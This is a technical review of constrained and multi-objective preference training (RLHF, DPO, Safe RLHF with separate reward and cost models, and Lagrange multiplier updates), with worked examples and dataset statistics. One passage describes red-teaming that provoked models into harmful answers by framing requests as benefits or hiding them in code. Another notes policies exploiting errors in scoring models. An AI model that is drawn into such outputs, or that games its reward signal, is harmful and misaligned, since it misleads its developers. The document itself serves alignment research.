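# Constrained and multi-objective methods in language model preference training

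## Preference training with more than one objective: the background

In preference training, developers use people's judgments of a language model's answers to change how it answers. Before this stage, the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and, usually, to imitate a smaller set of good answers that people wrote. Neither step teaches the model much about which of two fluent answers a person would prefer. Preference training adds that information, most often by fitting a scoring function to people's choices and then adjusting the model until its answers score well. When a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the adjustments, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

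Standard preference training optimizes a single score. But people want several things from an assistant, and some of these conflict, such as completeness and harmlessness, or the preferences of different groups of users. Constrained and multi-objective methods keep the scores separate and combine them by an explicit rule. Most of them reuse the parts of the single-score method, so this section starts with that method.

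### From comparisons to a trained model

The usual reference point is OpenAI's InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). A team of about 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses to the same prompt. Each ranking gives a set of pairs (36 for nine responses), and each pair records which response the contractor ranked higher.

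To turn pairs into a score, researchers assume the Bradley-Terry model. It posits a hidden number r(x, y) for the quality of response y to prompt x, and ties the choice between two responses to the difference of their numbers:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%.

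The reward model is a network that estimates this hidden number. Ouyang and colleagues took a language model, removed its final layer, and trained it to return a single number for a prompt and response. For each pair, the training loss is −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the winner and y_l the loser, so the network learns to score the winner well above the loser. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing, and the scores have no natural zero. Ouyang and colleagues shifted theirs so that the human-written answers averaged zero. The choice of zero matters little with a single score, but it matters when someone wants to set a limit on a harm score, because a comparison can show that one answer is worse than another without showing that either is acceptable.

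The next step is to make the model's answers score well without letting it drift too far. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the model in training gives response y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) for the probability under the reference model, which is the model as it stood before preference training. The objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

with the average taken over prompts and over the trained model's own responses. The second term is the KL penalty. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over those responses. It is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as the trained model shifts probability onto responses that were rare under the reference model. The coefficient β sets the price. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the reasons for paying it: the reward model is accurate only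 near the sort of text it learned from, and without the penalty the trained model can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

This objective has an exact solution:

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. For any one prompt, the objective for a policy π (a rule that assigns probabilities to responses) equals β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_r). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is zero when π equals π_r and negative otherwise, so π_r is the only best policy. It weights each response by its probability under the reference model times a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. One extra point of reward multiplies a response's relative odds by about 2.7 at β = 1 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

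For a real model, Z(x) is a sum over every possible text, which nobody can compute. The formula defines the target, and an algorithm has to approximate it.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) learns by trial and error. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. The algorithm samples a batch of behaviour from the current policy and estimates how much better or worse than expected each action turned out. It then makes several passes over the batch, raising the probability of the better actions and lowering that of the worse ones. Too large a step can ruin the policy, so PPO tracks the ratio between an action's new probability and its probability at sampling time, and removes the incentive to push that ratio beyond a band such as 0.8 to 1.2. On seven simulated robot tasks, scaled so that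 a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1, PPO with this clipping averaged 0.82, against −0.39 with no limit on the step. For language models, Ouyang and colleagues kept the clipping and also applied the KL penalty to each token. Clipping limits how far the model moves from the version that produced the latest batch, while the KL penalty limits how far it ends up from the reference model.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips both the separate reward model and the sampling. Rafailov and colleagues solved the formula above for the reward, which gives r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the intractable Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss on the language model itself:

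−log σ(β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))).

Minimising this loss over stored comparisons raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, with the largest corrections on pairs that the model orders wrongly. If the Bradley-Terry assumption holds and there is enough data, the optimum is π_r, the same policy that PPO is meant to find.

### Why one score falls short

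*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023), which uses separate reward and cost models, illustrates the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness with a request for advice on how to become a serial killer. One response refuses and mentions the legal risks, while the other complies with a long, well-organized answer. The second response is more complete, which makes it both more helpful and more harmful. An annotator who can give only one verdict has to weigh helpfulness against harm, and the dataset doesn't record how they weighed them.

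Ouyang and colleagues encountered this problem but deferred it. Their labelers prioritised helpfulness when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations, because the researchers said this was what they really cared about. PPO therefore maximised a score that reflected different priorities from those people used to grade the result.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic collected judgments of helpfulness and harmfulness separately. Some workers picked the more helpful of two responses, while others tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful one. Scoring models trained mainly on one dataset did much worse than chance on the other. This suggests that the two qualities were negatively related in the data, since unrelated qualities would give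 chance performance. Mixing the datasets helped, and larger scoring models handled the mixture better.

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, measured how much a mixed score loses. They trained 54 small reward models on Anthropic's data, some on the helpfulness part, some on the harmlessness part, and some on both. Of the test items that at least one of the two single-objective models got right, the mixed model also got 57% right on helpfulness tests and 62% on harmlessness tests. The mixed models mostly kept simple behaviour, with 87% retention on refusing offensive requests and above 90% on two ordinary instruction-following sets. Most of the loss was on finer distinctions. On one adversarial set, where the wrong answer looks helpful, the harmlessness models chose correctly 74% of the time, the helpfulness models 23%, and the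 mixed models 21%.

These figures call for caution. Counting an item as correct when either specialist got it right sets a high bar, and the harmlessness models' success on the adversarial set may partly reflect a tendency to give low scores to anything that looks eager to help. On an easy general set, they were right only 18% of the time. The models were also small, and Bai and colleagues' finding about size suggests that the interference shrinks with scale. Still, even a perfect single score would have to fix one exchange rate between help and harm, and use that same rate for people who disagree. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) raise this second problem in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*. Ouyang and colleagues' trained labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

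### The constrained problem and its Lagrangian

One solution is to maximise helpfulness while keeping harm below a set limit. The general framework for this is the constrained Markov decision process. In an ordinary Markov decision process, an agent moves through a series of states, choosing an action in each and collecting rewards, and the task is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) describes the constrained version as having several reward functions. The task is then to maximise the expected total of one while meeting a threshold for the expected total of each of the others.

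Language models need only a sliver of this. Ouyang and colleagues call their set-up a "bandit environment": a prompt comes in, the model gives one response, a score arrives at the end, and the episode is over. So the constrained problem is

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ b.

Here b is the budget and c is the cost model, a second network that scores harm. Unsafe responses get positive values and safe ones get negative values. The limit applies to the average cost over all prompts and responses, so individual responses can exceed it.

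The usual tool for such problems is the Lagrangian. It moves the constraint into the objective with a weight λ ≥ 0, the multiplier:

L(π, λ) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ · (E[c(x, y)] − b).

The aim is then to find the policy that maximises L and the multiplier λ that minimises it. If a policy is over budget, the bracket is positive and raising λ can make L arbitrarily low, so that policy cannot be the solution. If a policy is under budget, the bracket is negative and L is lowest at λ = 0, which removes the term. In training, the rule of thumb is to raise λ while the average cost is over budget and lower it while the average cost is under budget.

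For any fixed λ, the Lagrangian is the old KL-penalised objective with r − λc in place of r. (The λb term is the same for every policy and drops out.) The exact solution carries over, as Du, Kong and Srikant (2025) use it in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*:

π_λ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp((r(x, y) − λ c(x, y))/β) / Z_λ(x).

### A worked example with three responses

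In this example, a prompt has only three possible responses, all equally likely under the reference model, and β = 1. The first is a complete but harmful answer, with reward 3 and cost +4. The second is safe and useful, with reward 2 and cost −1. The third is a refusal, with reward 0 and cost −3.

With λ = 0, the probabilities are proportional to exp(3), exp(2) and exp(0), or 20.1, 7.4 and 1. The harmful answer has a probability of about 71%, and the average cost is about 2.5. If the budget is zero, the multiplier has to rise until the harmful answer's contribution to the average cost balances that of the other two. This requires 4·exp(3 − 4λ) = exp(2 + λ) + 3·exp(3λ), which gives λ ≈ 0.357.

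| Multiplier λ | Full and harmful | Safe and useful | Refusal | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% | 2.64 | 2.46 |
| 0.2 | 45.4% | 45.4% | 9.2% | 2.27 | 1.09 |
| 0.357 | 26.4% | 57.7% | 15.9% | 1.95 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.9% | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1.02 | −1.95 |

Meeting the budget lowers the average reward from 2.64 to 1.95. The new policy is closer to the reference model, so a smaller KL penalty offsets part of this loss, and the full objective falls only from 2.25 to 1.81. Raising λ further, to 1, nearly eliminates the harmful answer, but the refusal is then as likely as the useful answer.

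### What the constraint changes

Training without a budget on the score r − 0.357c, with the weight chosen in advance, would also produce the third row of the table. This is fixed weighting, and in the ideal case it can generally match the constrained solution. Huang and colleagues state that if some policy keeps the average cost strictly below the budget, there is a multiplier λ* at which the best policy for the constrained problem also maximises the Lagrangian. Since the KL penalty leaves only one maximiser, training with the fixed weight λ* must produce that same policy.

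Conversely, the best policy for any fixed weight w also solves the constrained problem when the budget equals that policy's average cost. If another policy had the same cost or less and a better KL-penalised reward, it would also have a better weighted score, so the first policy could not have been the best for w. In the example, a weight of 1 corresponds to a budget of about −1.95. Using a constraint changes how one finds the weight but does not enlarge the set of ideal policies one can reach.

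This argument depends on the KL penalty. Without it, the best policy within budget in the example mixes 20% harmful answers with 80% useful ones, for an average reward of 2.2. The matching multiplier is 0.2. At that weight the harmful and the useful answer both score 2.2, so every mixture of the two ties, including a policy that always gives the harmful answer. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* points out that knowing the right multiplier is not enough when many policies maximise the weighted score and only some of them respect the limit.

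*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) notes that the objective is concave (any local maximum is also the global one) over the set of all possible policies, but not over the parameters of a neural network. The paper's guarantee for networks reaches only a neighbourhood of the optimum, and the size of the gap depends partly on what the network can represent. Without concavity, the equivalence can fail. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives a one-variable example: minimise cos(x) between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin(x) below some level between 0 and 1. With a weight under 1 on the sine, the minimum is at π/2 and breaks the limit; with a weight over 1, it moves to 0 and gives up far more than the limit requires. No weight gives the right answer, which lies in between. The result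 for the ideal case is probably still a fair guide for large language models because they can represent so many policies, though this is a judgment rather than a proven result.

The stronger practical argument for constraints is that they shorten the search for the right setting. Nobody can tell before training what a weight of 0.357 will produce, and the weight needed changes whenever the scale of either score changes. A budget specifies the desired outcome directly. When Ramirez and colleagues tuned a fixed weight so that a network would keep half of its parameters, the search took seven full training runs, while a constrained method can do it in one. This advantage depends on people being able to interpret the cost scale. A budget of zero is meaningful only if the cost model's zero separates safe responses from unsafe ones.

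### The Pareto front and four ways to choose a point on it

Whichever route one takes, the outcome is a choice among trade-offs, and the standard vocabulary for these comes from multi-objective optimisation. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) defines one language model policy as Pareto-dominating another if it does at least as well on every objective and strictly better on at least one. A policy that no other policy dominates is Pareto-optimal, and the Pareto front is the set of scores that such policies achieve. Whether a policy is Pareto-optimal therefore depends on which objectives are used. In the three-response example, the policies π_λ trace the front between average cost and KL-penalised reward, but they are not optimal when plain reward is used instead. At an average cost of zero, the 20/80 mixture has a plain reward of 2.2 and π_λ only 1.95, because the KL penalty keeps π_λ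 near the reference model.

Researchers combine objectives in four main ways. Constrained methods set a limit for each constrained score and adjust a multiplier until the model meets it. Fixed weighting adds the scores using preset weights; *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) describes this as the conventional approach and notes that it requires a new training run for every set of weights. Weight interpolation avoids the reruns by training one model per objective from a common starting point and averaging their parameters, so a developer can change the trade-off afterwards. Max-min objectives raise whichever score, or whichever group's score, is currently lowest, so they need no preset weights.

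## Safe RLHF: separate reward and cost models

Dai and colleagues at Peking University describe Safe RLHF as the first method to combine constrained reinforcement learning with preference training for language models. It implements the constrained problem almost term by term. The team also released its data and code, which much of the later work on constrained training reuses.

### What the annotators judge

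Annotation has two stages. In the first, a crowdworker reads a prompt and one response, and checks the pair against 14 categories of harm, including hate speech, financial crime, self-harm and animal abuse. The worker labels the response "safe" only if it poses no risk in any category. In the second stage, the worker sees two responses to the same prompt and ranks them twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The worker has to say which response is more harmful even if both are safe or both are unsafe. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) had already used this scheme in *BeaverTails* to collect safety labels for 333,963 question-answer pairs and 361,903 comparisons.

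Dai and colleagues tested whether separate rankings for helpfulness and safety are easier to give than a combined one. They had workers judge the first round's responses again with a single overall preference. Workers agreed with one another on 61.65% of these combined judgments, compared with 69.00% for helpfulness alone and 66.53% for safety alone. Guessing would give about 50% agreement, so separating the two raised the margin over chance from roughly 12 points to between 17 and 19. Researchers who inspected samples of the work approved at least 90% of the separate judgments but fewer than 80% of the combined ones.

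Judging helpfulness and harmlessness separately brings a modest gain. Workers still disagreed on about a third of the safety comparisons, and in early consultations some found it hard to separate the two, so the team wrote guides with examples. Separation more clearly shifts the weighing of helpfulness against harm from the workers to the developers, who can change the balance without collecting new labels.

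### A cost scale with a fixed zero

The reward model is the standard one, trained on the helpfulness rankings. The cost model also has to fix the zero point, which rankings alone leave undefined. Take a pair in which y₁ is the more harmful response and y₂ the less harmful one. Let s be +1 for a response with the label "unsafe" and −1 for one with the label "safe". The loss is

−log σ(c(x, y₁) − c(x, y₂)) − log σ(s₁ · c(x, y₁)) − log σ(s₂ · c(x, y₂)).

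The first term is the usual ranking loss, applied to harm instead of quality. The other two are classification terms that push the cost of unsafe responses above zero and the cost of safe responses below zero.

Dai and colleagues show that the classification terms are comparisons too. They posit a hypothetical response y₀ that lies exactly on the border between safe and unsafe and has a cost of zero. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a response y is more harmful than y₀ is σ(c(x, y) − 0) = σ(c(x, y)). Labeling y "unsafe" is then equivalent to judging it more harmful than y₀, and labeling it "safe" is equivalent to judging it less harmful. Nobody has to write y₀, because only its cost enters the formula.

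This fixes the scale, so each cost corresponds to a probability of an "unsafe" label: 95% for a cost of +3, 50% for 0, and 5% for −3.

To test how much the safety labels matter, the team trained a cost model on the first round's rankings alone. It ordered 69.5% of test pairs correctly, but its sign matched the safety label only 55.4% of the time, in data where about half of the responses were safe. Adding the classification terms, which use the safety labels, raised these figures to 74.47% and 95.62%.

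*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) criticises the ranking term because it makes the cost model assign a higher cost to one of two harmless responses. The paper also shows two answers labelled "safe" that Safe RLHF's cost model scored as unsafe. The criticism is correct, but it doesn't explain these errors. If both responses are safe, the loss is lowest when the less safe one has half the (negative) cost of the other, for example −2 against −4. Both costs stay below zero, so the errors probably come from noisy labels or unfamiliar text. However, the differences that the ranking term creates among safe responses still count towards the average cost, so the language model can lower its cost by making an already safe answer more cautious.

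### One training step

The policy first writes responses to a batch of prompts. The reward model and the cost model score each finished response, and these scores, r and c, arrive at the last token. Every token also carries its own KL charge, k_t = log(π/π_ref). Safe RLHF subtracts this charge from the reward and adds it to the cost:

r̂_t = r_t − βk_t and ĉ_t = c_t + βk_t.

Next come two critics. A critic is a network that reads a partial response and predicts the total score still to come; one critic predicts reward and the other predicts cost. Comparing the predictions with the actual outcome gives two advantages for each token: how much more reward it brought than expected, and how much more cost. PPO's clipping rule turns the advantages into two losses, L_R and L_C, where lowering L_R raises the reward and lowering L_C would raise the cost. The combined loss therefore subtracts the second:

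L = (L_R − λL_C)/(1 + λ).

Suppose a token has a reward advantage of +1 and a cost advantage of +2. At λ = 0.2, its combined advantage is (1 − 0.4)/1.2 = +0.5, and the update makes the token more likely. At λ = 1, its combined advantage is (1 − 2)/2 = −0.5, and the update makes it less likely.

Safe RLHF adds another term that keeps the model good at imitating its earlier instruction data. After the policy update, the algorithm adjusts the multiplier using a running average of the cost.

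Dividing by 1 + λ keeps a large multiplier from producing huge updates. Because the KL charge appears in both scores, the division also changes what the policy is optimizing. Apart from the imitation term, the quantity to maximise works out as

E[r − λc]/(1 + λ) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Safe RLHF's division by 1 + λ makes the KL coefficient β(1 + λ) relative to r − λc, whereas the textbook Lagrangian keeps it at β. In the earlier example with three responses, a multiplier of 1 cut the harmful answer's probability to 0.9% without this division, but cuts it only to 6.3% with it. Raising the multiplier can compensate only up to a point, because as it grows, the ideal policy approaches a limit that weights each response by exp(−c/β).

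A step like this uses six large networks (the policy, the reference model, the two scoring models and the two critics), where ordinary PPO uses four. Du and colleagues cite the memory and computing requirements as a drawback. In the original experiments, each network had 7 billion parameters, and each round of training took 10 to 20 hours on a server with eight GPUs. Annotation cost about $70,000 in total, and the training equipment cost about $120,000.

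### Three rounds, from Alpaca-7B to Beaver-v3

Dai and colleagues started with a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, which is Meta's LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers. They chose it partly because it gives both harmful and harmless answers to the same prompts, which annotators can compare. They ran the pipeline three times, producing Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3. In each round, the latest model generated three to six responses per prompt, workers labeled them, and the team trained new reward and cost models before training the policy.

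Before the second and third rounds, researchers also tried to provoke the latest model into harmful answers, a practice called red-teaming, and added prompts that had worked to the prompt set. Some prompts asked for the benefits of something harmful. Beaver-v2, for example, listed the advantages of restricting access to education. Others hid the harmful request in a format such as code, and Beaver-v1 wrote a Python program that uses race to decide who is a good official.

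On the team's evaluation prompts, crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses harmful, against 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. In Elo scores computed from the workers' side-by-side comparisons, Beaver-v3 rated 363.86 points higher than Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 237.98 higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, this means that people would prefer its answer about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness. GPT-4's judgments of the same models gave a much smaller gain for helpfulness, 244.91 points, and a gain of 268.31 for harmlessness.

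These results are for the pipeline as a whole, and more than the policy changed between rounds. Each round used new prompts, labels and scoring models, and the cost limit became stricter after the first round. The KL penalty in each round was based on drift from the previous round's model, so it never applied to the total drift from Alpaca-7B.

Red-team prompts were only a small share of the data, 464 of about 4,900 prompts in the second round and 636 of about 5,550 in the third. The fresh responses probably mattered more. Both responses were unsafe in 44% of the pairs in the first round but only 6% in the third, so annotators in the last round were mostly comparing safe answers. From such comparisons, a model learns to be more helpful without becoming harmful.

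The evaluation set also resembles the later training data. It includes a tenth of the prompts from each red-team phase, along with prompts written for the 14 harm categories and prompts from public datasets. Researchers had aimed the red-team prompts at the earlier Beaver models, which probably makes those models look worse, and Beaver-v3 had trained on similar prompts. None of the reported comparisons repeats all three rounds with ordinary preference training, so it is unclear how much of the fall from 53% to 2.45% the constraint itself produced.

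The cost model's accuracy on safety labels, meanwhile, fell from 95.62% in the first round to 84.54% in the second, and was 85.88% in the third. About 89% of the responses in the third round's pairs were safe, so if the test data had the same mix, labeling every response safe would have been more accurate than using the cost model. The responses may have become harder to classify once the obviously harmful ones were gone. Even so, training relies on this model to determine whether the policy is within budget.

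### Comparisons within the first round

Comparisons that hold the responses fixed give better evidence about the method. Dai and colleagues took the first-round responses, collected a single overall preference for each pair, and trained with ordinary PPO. Helpfulness improved notably, but harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF. This comparison changes both the labels and the algorithm, so it supports Safe RLHF as a whole but does not show which of the two made the difference.

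A second experiment replaced the cost model with a plain safety classifier and used the classifier's raw output as the cost. Harmlessness again improved much less, probably because training a classifier to separate safe responses from unsafe ones does little to teach it how safe or unsafe each one is. Many responses are unsafe early in training, so the policy needs a signal for which of them are less bad, and the rankings provide it.

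The paper uses its third comparison to argue for an adaptive multiplier. The team trained models on the score r − νc, with the weight ν fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with Alpaca-7B's. The two lowest weights and the three highest improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced results, but Safe RLHF still did better.

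### Does an adaptive multiplier beat every fixed weight?

In the ideal case, Safe RLHF can't do better than every fixed weighting of reward and cost, because a fixed weight equal to its final multiplier, with the same KL penalty, leads to the same best policy. If Safe RLHF did do better than every fixed weight, the advantage must come from how the runs differed in practice.

The formula for the fixed score also omits Safe RLHF's division by 1 + ν. If the runs followed the formula with the same β of 0.1, the KL penalty at a fixed weight of 10 was 11 times weaker, relative to the scores, than Safe RLHF's penalty at a multiplier of 10. Even at a weight of 1, it was half as strong. A weaker penalty makes overoptimization more likely, so the runs with heavy weights may have failed partly because the models drifted too far. A fair comparison would divide the fixed scores by 1 + ν as well.

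The grid is also coarse, with no weights between 0.01 and 0.5 or between 2 and 5. In the three-response example, the right weight for a budget of zero was 0.357, and this grid would jump from an average cost of 2.4 to −0.8. Testing seven weights can show that the choice of weight matters, but it can't rule out a good weight that wasn't tested.

GPT-4's judging may have widened the gap. Its instructions for scoring harmlessness require that a safe response also "try to bring more helpful information". A model that curtly refuses risky prompts, as models trained with heavy weights tend to do, therefore loses points for harmlessness as well as helpfulness.

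Training dynamics could give the adaptive method an advantage, because real runs stop before they reach the optimum. For every method, the team picked a checkpoint that had learned enough but had not yet begun to exploit errors in the scoring models. The result therefore depends on the path training takes as well as the optimum. An adaptive multiplier can weight safety heavily while the model violates the safety constraint and reduce that weight later, which a constant weight cannot do.

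Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) offer some evidence for this in *Safe RLHF-V*, which extends the method to models that take images as well as text. During training, the multiplier climbed quickly to a preset cap, stayed there, oscillated, and finally fell to zero while the model remained safe. With the multiplier at zero, training maximises only helpfulness. Yet when they trained one of their models, Qwen2-VL-7B, on helpfulness alone, it won only 47.7% of safety comparisons with the starting model on MM-SafetyBench, a public benchmark, while the Safe RLHF-V version won 78.0%. Both runs ended with the same objective, so they would have had the same result if they had reached its optimum. The order in which training emphasised safety and helpfulness seems to have made a difference, at least for runs of this length.

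In a more useful test of fixed weights from the same paper, Ji, Chen and colleagues tried several starting values for the multiplier on Qwen2-VL-7B, either holding each one fixed or letting it adapt. With fixed values, the win rates for helpfulness and safety rose and fell roughly as a parabola, and extreme values produced gibberish. With adaptation, both win rates ended at about 70% wherever the multiplier started. They conclude that a fixed weight can hardly do well on both measures unless it is chosen carefully. The adaptive multiplier therefore looks like a reliable way to avoid searching for a weight, but it hasn't been shown to beat the best fixed one.

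### The PKU-SafeRLHF dataset

Much of the follow-up work uses *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), a larger dataset from the same university. It expands the 14 harm categories to 19 and adds three levels of severity, from minor harm that a person can deal with alone to severe harm that calls for a national response. It has 44,600 prompts, 265,000 question-answer pairs with safety labels, and 166,800 comparisons. Language models wrote more than three quarters of the prompts. GPT-4 suggested labels and explained them, and 28 human annotators made the final judgments. Crowdworkers agreed with the researchers 83.8% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 86.2% of the time.

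Some of the preference comparisons rank helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and others give a single overall preference. The team used both kinds to repeat the original experiment on Alpaca models built from three generations of Meta's Llama. They used the single preferences for ordinary preference training and the separate rankings for Safe RLHF. The table gives each trained model's win rate against its own starting model.

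| Starting model | Helpfulness, single preference | Helpfulness, separate rankings | Harmlessness, single preference | Harmlessness, separate rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca1 | 81.4% | 87.3% | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| Alpaca2 | 84.3% | 87.4% | 88.6% | 94.0% |
| Alpaca3 | 82.5% | 87.8% | 86.8% | 92.5% |

Separate rankings with Safe RLHF did better in every row, which confirms the direction of the 2023 result. But the margins are fairly small, and on Alpaca1 the two approaches were nearly equal on harmlessness. The original experiment had suggested that a single preference is a poor way to make a model harmless, but with better data, ordinary preference training achieved most of the same improvement in harmlessness. As in the original, both the labels and the algorithm changed, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

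Ji, Hong and colleagues also tested the zero point of the cost scale. Annotators graded responses for safety, with grades of 3 or lower counting as unsafe, and the cost model's zero fell between grades 3 and 4. On this data, a budget of zero therefore corresponds to the border people draw between safe and unsafe responses. Outside preference training, *AprielGuard* (2025) uses the safety labels as a benchmark for moderation filters. Most of the filters it compares score about 0.9 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed harm and false alarms (1 is perfect).

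The rankings are easier to misuse because annotators marked the safer of two responses, which is often still harmful. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to assess 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and found that 82.2% of the preferred responses were unsafe. Only 16% of the pairs had a safe winner and an unsafe loser. When both responses are unsafe, a method like DPO teaches the model to prefer one harmful answer to another. Safe RLHF's cost model is less exposed to this problem because its classification terms train it to give both responses a positive cost, whichever is ranked safer.

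### How far the results carry over

Dai and colleagues tested one 7-billion-parameter model on single-turn conversations, and acknowledge that a newer base model would probably do better. Later work has extended the method to other model families. Ji, Chen and colleagues used a version called Safe RLHF-V to make three image-and-text models safer and more helpful on their own test set, as judged by GPT-4o. Win rates against the starting models ranged from 57.9% to 68.9% for safety and from 63.0% to 77.0% for helpfulness. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, Safe RLHF-V gave up much of the available safety in exchange for helpfulness, reaching a safety win rate of 57.9%, compared with 95.7% when the model was trained on safety alone.

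That paper also reports that plain updates of the multiplier could make the model collapse, which the text-only work had not reported, so the team introduced the cap. Harm was also harder to learn than helpfulness. With 5,000 comparisons, the reward model ranked 82.2% of test pairs correctly and the cost model only 54.5%. With 30,000, the figures were 86.3% and 80.4%, and the sign of the cost was right 89.7% of the time. A small safety dataset can thus produce a cost model that is barely better than guessing, which makes the constraint unreliable.

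The larger gap in the evidence concerns model size. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) reuses the Alpaca instruction data and the Peking University preference data but replaces the average-cost limit with one meant to hold with high probability. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (July 2026) runs its safety experiments on Alpaca-7B with 10,000 PKU-SafeRLHF samples, and its other base model has 8 billion parameters. The multimodal tests also used 7-billion-parameter models. The recipe works on several small models in these studies, but it is unclear how much a separate cost model would add for a much larger language model, especially since Bai and colleagues found that larger scoring models cope better with mixed data.

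## Setting the cost budget and updating the multiplier

A developer who uses a constraint chooses a budget instead of a weight, and training must find the matching multiplier. Both steps are harder than they look in the Lagrangian formula. The budget applies to a learned score with no natural unit, and the multiplier can adjust too slowly, overshoot or grow without bound.

### What a budget of −3 means

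A limit on a learned cost has no unit, unlike a limit on spending or on collisions per hour. In Safe RLHF, the safety labels set the zero point of the cost scale, and a cost of −3 corresponds to about a 5% chance of an "unsafe" label. A budget of −3 limits the average cost, but an average of −3 does not mean that 5% of responses are unsafe. For example, a tenth of the responses could score +6 and the rest −4.

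Dai and colleagues changed the budget and the multiplier's settings between rounds:

| Round | Budget | Initial multiplier | Multiplier learning rate α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 3 | −3 | 1 | 0.04 |

The budget was probably stricter in the second round because the first round had worked. Most responses scored below zero after the first round, so a budget of zero would hardly have constrained the second.

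The same budget can represent a different limit in each round, because each round had a new cost model trained on new responses. From the second round on, the training loss also included 0.01 times the squared cost, which pulls all scores towards zero. Without this term, the loss for a clearly safe response keeps falling as its cost goes to minus infinity. Adding the term gives the loss a minimum at a cost of about −3.4, if we ignore the ranking term. A budget of −3 would therefore probably have been easier to meet under the first round's cost model. A developer who retrains a cost model can check for such shifts by scoring the same labelled responses with the old and new versions. Some work on overoptimization, covered later, finds thresholds by search instead.

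### Three updates by hand

After each policy update, Safe RLHF takes a moving average C̄ of recent costs and compares it with the budget b. The multiplier then changes by

ln λ_new = ln λ + α · λ · (C̄ − b).

Updating ln λ instead of λ keeps the multiplier positive. The extra factor λ comes from the chain rule, since the derivative of λ · (C̄ − b) with respect to ln λ is λ · (C̄ − b).

With the second round's settings, and moving averages chosen for illustration, three updates look like this:

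| Moving average | Violation | Change in ln λ | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | +2.0 | 0.04 × 0.500 × 2.0 = +0.040 | 0.520 |
| −1.5 | +1.5 | 0.04 × 0.520 × 1.5 = +0.031 | 0.537 |
| −3.5 | −0.5 | 0.04 × 0.537 × (−0.5) = −0.011 | 0.531 |

The next policy update divides its loss by 1 + λ. At λ = 0.531, the reward has a weight of 1/1.531, or 65%, and the cost has the remaining 35%.

The KL penalty is split between the reward and the cost, and its total weight in this loss stays constant as the multiplier changes. Dai and colleagues set each share to β/2. The previous section's formulas wrote each share as β, so β there equals 0.05, half the paper's setting of 0.1. That section's comparison with fixed weights also needs correcting. At a weight of 10, the relative KL penalty in the fixed-weight runs was about 5.5 times weaker than in Safe RLHF, not 11 times, and at a weight of 1 the two were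 equal.

### Slow reactions, overshoot and impossible budgets

Because of the factor λ, a small multiplier changes very slowly. With α = 0.04 and a steady violation of 2, one update raises a multiplier of 1 to 1.08, but a multiplier of 0.01 only to 0.010008. Climbing from 0.01 to 1 takes about 1,240 updates. The more common additive rule, which adds α times the violation to λ and replaces negative results with zero, takes 13. Safe RLHF's rule has a partial safeguard: a small multiplier also falls slowly, so a short period within the cost budget can't bring it close to zero.

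Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022) argue in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that methods that update the multiplier are hard to use because they are sensitive to its starting value and learning rate. Results from language models suggest that the starting value matters less there, since the adaptive Safe RLHF-V runs ended with similar win rates from several starting values.

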